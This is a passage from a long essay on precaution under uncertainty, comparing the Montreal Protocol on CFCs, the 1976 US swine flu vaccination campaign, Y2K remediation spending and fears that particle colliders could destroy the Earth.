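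On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole, measuring chlorine monoxide and ozone every few seconds. As it entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell. On some stretches, even small changes in one matched opposite changes in the other. Rising air could have explained the low ozone, but not this pattern or such high concentrations of chlorine monoxide. The scientists announced their preliminary findings two weeks later.

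Accounts differ on how much the unexplained hole influenced the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because its cause was unknown, and that the treaty responded to theory. The political scientist Karen Litfin has argued that the hole nevertheless made delegates and the public far readier to accept precaution. They may both be partly right. The scientific case that delegates discussed was about growth in CFC production, which was rising again by the mid-1980s. Models that predicted a small ozone loss if emissions stayed constant predicted a much larger one if they grew by a few percent a year. DuPont accepted the need for international limits in September 1986, a year before the aircraft data, although it also stood to sell the substitutes. But similar arguments had failed to produce any controls in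 the Vienna Convention, two months before news of the hole.

The cuts agreed in Montreal were too small to stop CFCs from accumulating. By 1987 the air held very roughly 18 years' worth of emissions. CFC-12 lasts about a century, so natural processes were removing less than a fifth of what industry released each year. Emissions would have had to fall by more than four fifths to stop its concentration from rising.

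The later tightening relied much more on evidence. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move this quickly because the original treaty required regular scientific reviews. The treaty had begun as a partial precaution with a procedure for strengthening it, the reverse of the approach at Asilomar, where biologists began with strict rules and a procedure for relaxing them.

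### The world without controls

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3% a year. The model calculated chemistry, sunlight and air movements together, so that a loss of ozone could change temperatures and winds, which in turn affected the ozone.

In this simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar losses lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air there had cooled enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

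The size of this disaster depends heavily on the assumed growth. At 3% a year, production doubles every 23 years and reaches about 12 times its 1980 level by 2065. That rate is modest compared with the 1960s, when American fluorocarbon output grew by 8.7% a year. But people would hardly have kept increasing production for 80 years while the ozone layer visibly disappeared. Even without the 1974 warning, the ozone hole would have prompted controls at some point. The simulation by Newman and colleagues therefore estimates the benefit of having controls at all, which would be much larger than the benefit of adopting them in 1987 instead of 1995. The tropical collapse is also a prediction about conditions that nobody has observed.

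The simulation also changes the estimate of f. Actual worldwide ozone loss reached about 5% in the early 1990s, partly because of a volcanic eruption. That loss was unavoidable by the time the evidence was conclusive and will take decades more to disappear, but it is less than a tenth of the loss simulated for 2065. If emissions had stayed constant, as the forecasts of the early 1980s assumed, the same 5% would have been most or all of the harm. Long lifetimes make past emissions irreversible, but when emissions are growing fast, most of the possible damage comes from emissions that people can still prevent.

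### Substitutes and their cost

Replacing CFCs proved easier than industry had predicted in the 1970s. The new spray-can propellants were cheaper than CFCs, though flammable. Electronics companies had regarded CFC solvents as essential, but many found they could clean circuit boards with water-based products or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Refrigeration was harder and required new chemicals and redesigned equipment. DuPont resumed its research on these in 1986, when international limits began to look likely. So estimates of C made before regulation were too high partly because companies had little reason to look for alternatives until they expected to need them.

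The replacements for CFCs later caused a climate problem. Companies first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) points out. In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, which scientists estimate will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs and HCFCs also warm the climate, so phasing them out still reduced warming overall.

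Since the early 1990s, richer countries have helped poorer ones pay to phase out ozone-depleting substances. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The Secretariat says 99.5% of these substances have been phased out so far.

### The ozone layer in 2026

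The Antarctic hole was unusually large in 2026, averaging 9.6 million square miles during the peak season, more than twice the area of the United States. It was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to the weather. The large-scale atmospheric waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September, so a wider area stayed cold enough for the clouds to form. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, when ozone-depleting substances peaked. Ozone loss within the hole was less severe than in the worst years of the past two decades.

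The year before, the hole had been one of the smallest in recent decades. The United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026), put its maximum shortfall of ozone at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Two such different years in a row are weak evidence of the trend, which depends on the slow decline in chlorine. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

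Governments also underestimated the emissions from one of the treaty's exemptions. They exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products because they expected only 0.5% to leak and production to decline. Instead, this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% leaks, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of ozone over the mid-latitudes by seven years (range six to 11).

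Air measurements have also revealed more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can explain. At the November 2026 meeting, governments asked for more analysis of the discrepancy. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

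## The swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American against a strain of influenza that had so far spread among people at only one army base. Unlike the governments that later signed the Montreal Protocol, Ford's officials committed to the full precaution from the start, and they never said what evidence would make them stop. The feared pandemic did not come, and the vaccine appeared to paralyse a small number of recipients.

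### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with coughs and fever. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior army doctor that they had influenza, and the doctor sent him samples to settle the bet. Goldfield's laboratory found Victoria, the usual strain at the time, and a second virus that it could not identify. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the second virus as swine flu. It had infected four of the men, including one who had died after an overnight march.

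*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, uses interviews and official files to reconstruct what followed. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. That virus had since disappeared from people but persisted in pigs, so few people under 50 had antibodies against it. Blood tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus, which meant it could pass between people. But only 13 men were known to have fallen ill with it, and by March investigators had found no human transmission anywhere else in the world.

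### Three theories and very few pandemics

Three theories made the outbreak look like the start of something larger. The first was that pandemics came every eleven years. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, cited those of 1946, 1957 and 1968 in a newspaper article that appeared, by coincidence, on the day the CDC identified the virus. The second was that old strains returned after 60 or 70 years, once most people with immunity had died. The 1957 virus seemed to resemble that of 1889, and the 1968 virus that of 1898. The third was that a new strain in humans had always led to a major epidemic.

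All three theories rested on a few observations. Kilbourne's own cycle pointed to 1979, while the two doctors who proposed the recycling theory had expected a swine-type virus between about 1985 and 1991. One historical review found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, 10 to 49 years apart. As for the third theory, scientists had been able to isolate flu viruses only since the 1930s and had seen just two undisputed changes of strain with wide effects, in 1957 and 1968. A new strain that infected a few hundred people and died out would probably have gone unnoticed, and the one at Fort Dix was discovered because of a bet.

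The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these numbers. Few expected a very severe one, since antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918. The members agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

### The option that was missing

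David Sencer, the CDC's director, turned this advice into a memorandum for the president with four options:

1. Do nothing beyond the usual arrangements.
2. Encourage manufacturers to make enough vaccine for everyone, buy some of it, and let people get their injections in the ordinary way.
3. Buy vaccine for the whole population and give it through federal and state agencies.
4. Do the same, but bring in private doctors as well.

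Sencer recommended the fourth option, which would cost $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. None of the options was to stockpile the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the committee, had raised this possibility at the March meeting. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies, and he asked what evidence would make the government switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, but nobody answered him.

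Sencer had already discussed the idea of stockpiling the vaccine with his staff and rejected it. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination, but the infection takes hold in days, and air travellers could carry it across the country. There was also a political objection. One of two senior health officials warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would conclude that the government had done nothing.

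The committee's doubts disappeared as its advice moved up through the government. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He was treating a modest chance of a pandemic as a certainty and assuming that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Ford tried to test the advice on 24 March by asking a group of experts for objections and offering to hear doubts in private. The group did not include Alexander, and nobody in it spoke up, though one expert later regretted his silence. Ford announced the campaign that afternoon.

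### How fast could stored vaccine reach people?

The dispute about stockpiling was over f, the unavoidable share of the harm. If the government waited for a second outbreak, some people would fall ill before the vaccine could protect them, and the disagreement was over how many.

Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, supported the campaign in March, but at a meeting in June he argued for a stockpile. He wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in one or two days. Sencer and his deputy William Foege replied that a vaccination programme would take two to three months even if everything went well, and that a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. Their figures implied a high f, and Sabin's a low one. The committees sided with Sencer, partly because state officials said their plans would lose momentum if they changed course.

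Neither side had good evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg found only one written CDC study of stockpiling, which assumed that clinics would close on Sundays and have to recruit many new workers in the emergency. Some state officials later claimed that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months. The campaign gives some support to Sencer's pessimism. It reached 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that pace, 200 million would have taken 31 weeks. But there was no visible epidemic, and many local officials doubted that they needed the campaign. A real outbreak would have brought out more volunteers and more people seeking vaccination.

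### Evidence from the spring and summer

The vaccine could not be ready before the summer, so there was time to learn more. In England, Beare and Craig gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms. They concluded that the virus was not especially contagious, that a pandemic was very unlikely and that mass vaccination was unnecessary. An American study on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reports both results and cites a press report that the programme's scientists knew of the English study.

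Those scientists had some reason not to rely on the study, because it was weak evidence about how dangerous the disease would be. If none of six people becomes seriously ill, the true rate of serious illness could still be almost 40% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even the 1918 virus killed only a small percentage of those it infected. Growing a virus in the laboratory can also weaken it before volunteers receive it.

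The absence of new cases was better evidence. By late July there had been no swine flu outbreak anywhere for about six months, even though it was midwinter in the southern hemisphere. Most specialists thought the odds of a pandemic were falling. Field trials had shown that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them a fever. Children had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics, and there was not enough vaccine to give them all two doses.

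None of this changed the decision. On 19 July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether the assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that a probability described as "unknown" cannot fall. If Cooper had given Ford even a rough figure in March, he would have had to say in July whether it was lower.

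By then the campaign had also nearly collapsed because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who refused to bottle the vaccine without insurance. Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when a mysterious lung disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu was a suspected cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out, but within a week Congress had passed a law under which people who believed the vaccine had harmed them would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

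### Forty million injections

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. The deaths were probably coincidental. Among 100,000 people in their early seventies, 10 to 12 die on an average day, so when a campaign reaches millions of old people, some will by chance die on the day they are vaccinated. Most of the states soon resumed vaccination.

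In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder in which paralysis spreads up the body and can stop a person from breathing. More reports followed. Because the syndrome also occurs without vaccination, the CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states to compare its frequency in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. It seemed more common among the vaccinated, and the government suspended the campaign on 16 December. By then the CDC had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

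In January 1977 the committee estimated that vaccination had raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, and put the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths, roughly a tenth of which would have happened anyway. The CDC's later estimate is similar, at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

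| | |
|---|---|
| Voted by Congress | $135 million |
| Spent by the federal health department | Over $100 million |
| Spent by state and local agencies | About $24 million |
| Civilians vaccinated | Over 40 million |
| Lawsuits | Over 4,100 |
| Compensation paid | $83 million |
| Swine flu pandemics prevented | None |

Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal costs together roughly equalled what the government had spent on the campaign. One benefit was that the CDC built a much better system for detecting side effects, without which it might have missed the link to Guillain-Barré syndrome.

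The campaign also hindered protection against Victoria flu, which was actually circulating. Manufacturers had stopped making Victoria vaccine to free capacity, and had mixed their existing stock with the swine flu vaccine for elderly and chronically ill people. When the government suspended the swine flu vaccine, it therefore suspended the Victoria vaccine too. Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January 1977, and the new health secretary had to release the mixture despite the known risk.

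### Separating preparation from action

If a vaccine proves unnecessary, the government can throw the doses away and lose the money it spent on them, but nobody can undo an injection. Making the vaccine and injecting it also had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed a decision within about two weeks in March because they had to secure the eggs in which they grew the virus. Injections could not start until July at the earliest, and they started in October.

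Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer's central mistake was to combine ordering the vaccine and injecting it in a single "go or no go" decision, due by the earlier of the two deadlines. They would have ordered the vaccine in March, prepared the clinics, and started injections only in response to a clearly understood trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Ford would then have lost almost nothing by waiting for evidence, because there was no vaccine to inject during those months anyway. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, explained that the White House did not separate the decisions because Sencer had presented everything as urgent and staff saw no reason to make the president "decide twice".

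Neustadt and Fineberg accept that making vaccination wait for a trigger also has a drawback. Nobody could predict from a laboratory test how deadly a flu virus would be, so waiting for proof meant waiting until people somewhere had died of it.

Hansen and Tickner class the campaign as a false alarm, but they think it "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew then. Their defence is strong for the decision to order vaccine. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States an estimated $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Even a 5% chance of another like 1957 meant an expected loss of $350 million, while vaccine that might prevent much of the damage cost $100 million. In both earlier pandemics the vaccine had come too late for most people. Neustadt and Fineberg also think it reasonable to start production at the first hint of a deadly strain.

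The defence does not justify Ford's promise in March to vaccinate everyone. The possibility of a pandemic was a reason to prepare to vaccinate, but Ford did not have to commit to doing so six months early. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that officials should have examined dissenting views before deciding.

The decision to begin injections in October is harder to judge than the campaign's reputation suggests. At the rates estimated in 1977, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. A pandemic like that of 1957 might have killed 70,000. If vaccinating in advance would have saved half of those people and a stockpile none, a 0.3% chance of such a pandemic was enough to justify going ahead, counting deaths alone. If vaccinating in advance would have saved only 3,500 more people than a stockpile, the chance had to be about 3%. In March most of the committee would have put it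 at least that high. By October it was surely lower, but nobody had said by how much or worked out how quickly stored vaccine could reach people. Nor did anyone yet know how often the vaccine would cause paralysis, which was Alexander's reason for not injecting healthy people until the virus reappeared.

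## The year 2000 computer bug

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers could test how a computer would handle the new year by setting its clock forward, whereas health officials in 1976 had no safe way to find out whether the Fort Dix virus would cause a pandemic. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had always been small.

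### A certain fault with uncertain effects

A program that stores only the last two digits of a year works out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the last two digits of the current year. This gives 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but 0 − 60 = −60 in 2000. Expiry dates went wrong in the same way, so a bank card valid until 2000 could appear to have expired in 1900. In 1992 Mary Bandar, an American aged 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in 1888 and 92 − 88 = 4.

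Programmers adopted two-digit years in the 1960s, when computer storage was expensive and much data was on 80-character punched cards. They did not expect their programs to last until the end of the century. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes several related faults. Some personal computers would reset to 1980. Some programs left out 29 February 2000, because their writers knew that century years are usually not leap years but forgot that every fourth one is.

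Anyone who read such a program could prove in advance that its subtraction would go wrong, but people were unsure how many programs did such calculations and what the wrong answers would cause. A wrong date on a receipt was harmless, but an error that stopped a machine could halt a factory. People were least sure about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pipelines and industrial equipment. There were about 7 billion of them in 1996, and few owners knew which ones used dates. Some forecasters also feared that failures would spread from one company or utility to the next.

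### Tests with the clock set forward

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut an assembly plant in Michigan and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks that recorded working hours stopped. A year later a Swedish nuclear utility entered 1 January 2000 into a reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. When engineers tried the same test on the systems of London's Millennium Dome, the error messages scrolled off the screen too fast to read.

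Engineers could choose when to run these tests, get evidence before the harm, and put the clock back afterwards. Nobody can run a reversible test like this with a new flu virus or a mirror bacterium. The unavoidable share of the harm, f, was close to zero for any fault the tests found early enough to repair.

The tests also showed that dangerous faults were rarer than many people had assumed. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three, had a problem with the year 2000. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had brought the forecast down to 0.001%, or ten chips in a million.

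But engineers could not easily test everything. Some electricity experts told Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, that nobody could test the central systems that control the flow of power. Organisations also kept many of their results private. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, complains that Britain's medical devices regulator refused to run a clearing house for information, so hundreds of hospitals had to write separately to the same manufacturers. Sharing information about faults could be very valuable. On 31 December 1996, an aluminium plant shut down because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. Its operators warned a sister plant in Tasmania, where staff overrode the same software in time.

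### From ignored warnings to a worldwide campaign

In 1986 Anderson was working for a bank that was installing new accounting software. His manager warned that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, when it had to handle deposits maturing in 2000. The board had already approved the project, and senior staff rejected the warning angrily. The manager resigned, and the bank later spent a very large sum on repairs.

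Most organisations were slow to act. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had done a full audit. By 1997 most audit firms were telling clients that they could not approve the accounts without assurances about critical systems, which got the attention of company boards. President Clinton set up a national council in February 1998. A year later the United Nations and the World Bank helped create a centre to coordinate work between countries.

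Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale* (2002), call the campaign an unexpected example of the precautionary principle, because its champions included companies and governments that routinely opposed precaution over global warming. One likely reason for the difference is that repairs mostly protected the company that paid for them, whereas emissions cuts would mostly have protected other people.

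Repairs became cheaper as the deadline approached. In 1996 experts put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of program code and expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because companies developed software that found and corrected dates automatically. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which was backed by the United Nations, concluded that late starters had benefited from tools and knowledge that early starters had paid for.

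Estimates of the total cost vary widely:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.3 |
| US Commerce Department | All US government and business | About 100 |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm | United States | 134 |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | 150–225 |
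| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | 200 |
| IDC | World | 320 |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 |

The federal figure is probably the most reliable, because it covers a single government's own spending. There was no agreed method for calculating the others, and some organisations multiplied their lines of code by a standard price. Thomas, who led this work internationally for the consultancy Deloitte, puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but calls the range "not well evidenced". The totals also include equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway, so the precaution cost less than the totals.

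### What failed in 2000

The most serious known failure was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. A program there combined a blood test with a pregnant woman's age, weight and stage of pregnancy to estimate her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. That chance rises with age, and from January 2000 the program got women's ages wrong. The hospital told about 150 women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high. Four women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Nobody detected the error for four months. Thomas reports that a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

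Most other failures were minor. A New York video shop billed a customer $91,250 for a film that was apparently 100 years overdue. The US government paid $50 million in medical bills a day late. The repairs caused some failures, including one that stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas also lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, but the Senate committee's much longer list contains none. The nearest case is a Ukrainian nuclear plant that lost 45% of its output.

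The committee could not verify every incident on its list, and it thought many more had gone unreported. Official bodies in 32 countries reported no problems, although reliable news services had found problems in many of those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said people abroad were often too embarrassed to mention their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Many small faults could have gone unreported, but a long power cut or a bank collapse could hardly have escaped notice.

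### Was the money wasted?

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues, as he had in 1999, that the year 2000 problem was mostly a scare. He thinks most organisations should have chosen to "fix on failure", which meant waiting to see what broke and then repairing it, except for a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

Quiggin's main evidence is that those who did little to prepare were not badly affected. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Taskforce 2000, a British public-private body set up to raise awareness of the bug, advised travellers to avoid Italy over the New Year. The faults later reported in Italy were mostly in courts, small-town governments and medical equipment. Many American school districts had seemed unprepared, but only two of 51 mentioned specific problems in January, a faulty water heater and wrong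 dates on a few old computers, according to Education Week (2000). Small firms had more trouble than his account suggests. The Senate committee's list includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, but few small firms anywhere suffered lasting damage.

Anderson reached a similar conclusion three weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight could not have influenced him. He had helped survey more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge, which ran everything from student kitchens to particle accelerators. Most of the faulty equipment only needed its date reset. The university had to replace some radiation counters, door locks and alarms, but their failure would not have been catastrophic. If a door lock had failed, a locksmith could have fitted an ordinary one in half an hour. Anderson thought a small business owner who did nothing was probably acting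 rationally.

Defenders of the spending reply that countries such as Italy had fewer computers at risk. The Cooperation Center had made this argument before the New Year, when it predicted that less computerised countries would have only minor problems. Afterwards it compared 50 countries by dividing each one's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computers. Spending per line was about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. So Italy had not ignored the problem, but these figures probably understate the difference, because the United States had spent most of its money before 1999. Dividing IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States by the country's 172 million lines gives $779, eight times Italy's figure for 1999. Large Italian companies had also spent something earlier, so the real ratio was probably lower.

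The centre compared only spending, and it found no significant differences in how countries had fared. Quiggin also doubts that Italy was much less exposed, since it was a rich country with computers everywhere. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more old software, where the fault was most common. Having fewer computers may explain why Venezuela escaped serious trouble, but it explains Italy's case less well.

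There is better evidence for another defence, which is that late starters used products others had already repaired. Anderson noticed that British companies were spending enormous sums while Korean and Czech companies with similar equipment did nothing, and he thought they "could not both be right". But a manufacturer that corrected its product for British customers could supply the same correction in Korea. Cambridge's own scanners would have failed without their makers' repairs. American multinationals also paid for work abroad, and Motorola helped keep paging and radio networks running in Italy, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*. Quiggin asks why Australia did not copy Italy and let others pay. That would have been cheaper for many organisations, but not everyone could have waited, because someone had to make the repairs first.

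Defenders also say that unprepared organisations got by because they could mend faults quickly or work by hand. This supports Quiggin's case for most systems. American surveys before the New Year found that over 70% of companies had already had date failures, almost none of which the public had noticed. But fixing on failure works only if people can notice and repair the fault quickly and reverse the harm. In Sheffield the staff did not notice the fault for four months, and the women affected could not recover that time. Anderson knew from experience that major changes to large payment systems could take years. Fixing on failure also requires enough programmers to handle simultaneous faults, which was easier in January 2000 because most large organisations had already finished their repairs.

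The Senate committee judged that the spending was "indeed necessary", relying on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, before the forecast for embedded chips fell sharply. It had spent two years urging organisations to make the repairs, and it did not estimate what would have happened if they had done less. Its conclusion is reasonable for decisions made in 1997 or 1998, but it does little to justify checking minor equipment late in 1999.

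Quiggin thinks the evidence for a cheaper policy was decisive by mid-1999. On 1 July, American states began a budget year that ran into 2000. The only reported problem was in Nebraska, where technicians upgrading a database erased about 2,500 arrest warrants and then restored them from backups, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999). Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical failures by then, so he expected none in 2000. This was good evidence about budgeting and accounting systems, which already handled dates in 2000, but weaker evidence about machines whose clocks had not yet reached the new year. States had also repaired many of their systems by then.

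Even if Quiggin was right about the evidence, it came too late to save most of the money. By IDC's figures, the United States spent $34 billion on the bug in 1999, about a quarter of its total. A change of policy in July could have saved only part of that.

The spending was easiest to justify for large, old systems that people depended on and could not quickly repair. Quiggin agrees in *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, that critical systems needed attention, but he recalls officials checking fax machines and microwave ovens as well. A failed fax machine does little harm, and its owner can replace it, so even a high chance of failure would not have justified much precaution. Nobody has worked out how much of the money went on each kind of system.

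### How a successful precaution removes the evidence

The BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* includes a joke by the journalist Daniel Finkelstein, who compared the officials who claimed success to a man selling tiger repellent in a London high street and boasting that no tiger has hurt any of his customers. As in the early years of recombinant DNA research, the absence of accidents could mean either that the precautions had worked or that there had been little danger. The quiet New Year in organisations that had made repairs therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the repairs were needed.

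The effect of the repairs can be judged only by comparing repaired systems with similar ones that nobody repaired. Countries make a poor comparison because those that spent less may have had less at risk, and they benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Users of the same product make a better one. Some American merchants had not installed a free update to their CyberCash payment software, and after the New Year their customers were charged more than once for the same purchase. Merchants who had installed the update avoided this fault.

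The most direct way to test whether the repairs were needed is to leave a few systems unrepaired. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* reports that one American state did this with three computers, which shut down when they reached 1 January 2000. Three computers are too few to give a failure rate, and a shutdown alone does not show how much harm would have followed. A proper study would have taken a random sample of unrepaired systems, set the clocks on copies of them forward to 2000, and recorded what failed, who would have noticed and how much it cost to fix. Researchers could then have compared that cost with the cost of repairing everything in advance. Engineers could have done this on real machines, whereas atmospheric scientists had to simulate a world without controls on CFCs.

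They had already done thousands of such tests, but private organisations withheld most of the details because of legal liability, security and commercial secrecy. Governments had little reason to ask for those details afterwards. Quiggin points out that a manager who recommended waiting would have taken the blame for any failure, while one who recommended full repairs could credit them for a quiet New Year. Australia's national effort cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

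## Fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, 1999 to 2010

In 1999, and again in 2008, critics warned that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Nobody could safely test this hazard by switching on the machine, whereas engineers preparing for the year 2000 could set a computer's clock forward and then put it back. As with the ignition of the atmosphere, f was 1, because a disaster would leave nobody to act on the evidence. Physicists had one other source of evidence, since particles from space had been colliding at higher energies for billions of years, apparently without harm. They and their critics disagreed about how much that record proved and how small a risk had to be before anyone could accept it on behalf of everyone else.

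### Strange matter, a new vacuum and black holes

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on. Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, planned to do this with gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). In July 1999 a popular science magazine printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a former nuclear safety officer, who asked whether RHIC might create a black hole. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that the physicist Frank Wilczek rejected that idea in his reply but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but reporters took up the story.

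Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many quarks of a third kind, called strange. Some theorists had suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a positive charge would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in a solid, like any other nucleus. A negative one would attract nuclei and might absorb them, become negative again and absorb more. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that a negative strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

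The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a violent collision pushed a tiny region into a lower state, that region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The third fear, raised by Wagner, was that a collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make a black hole, which would then swallow the Earth. This was easy to dismiss at RHIC. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that gravity in its collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. Black holes became a serious question only later, with a new theory and a more powerful machine.

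### Collisions that nature has already run

Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that collide with matter throughout space. If a collision in a laboratory could destroy a planet, the same collision in nature should already have destroyed some. In 1983 the proposal to build RHIC prompted Piet Hut and Martin Rees to apply this argument to vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

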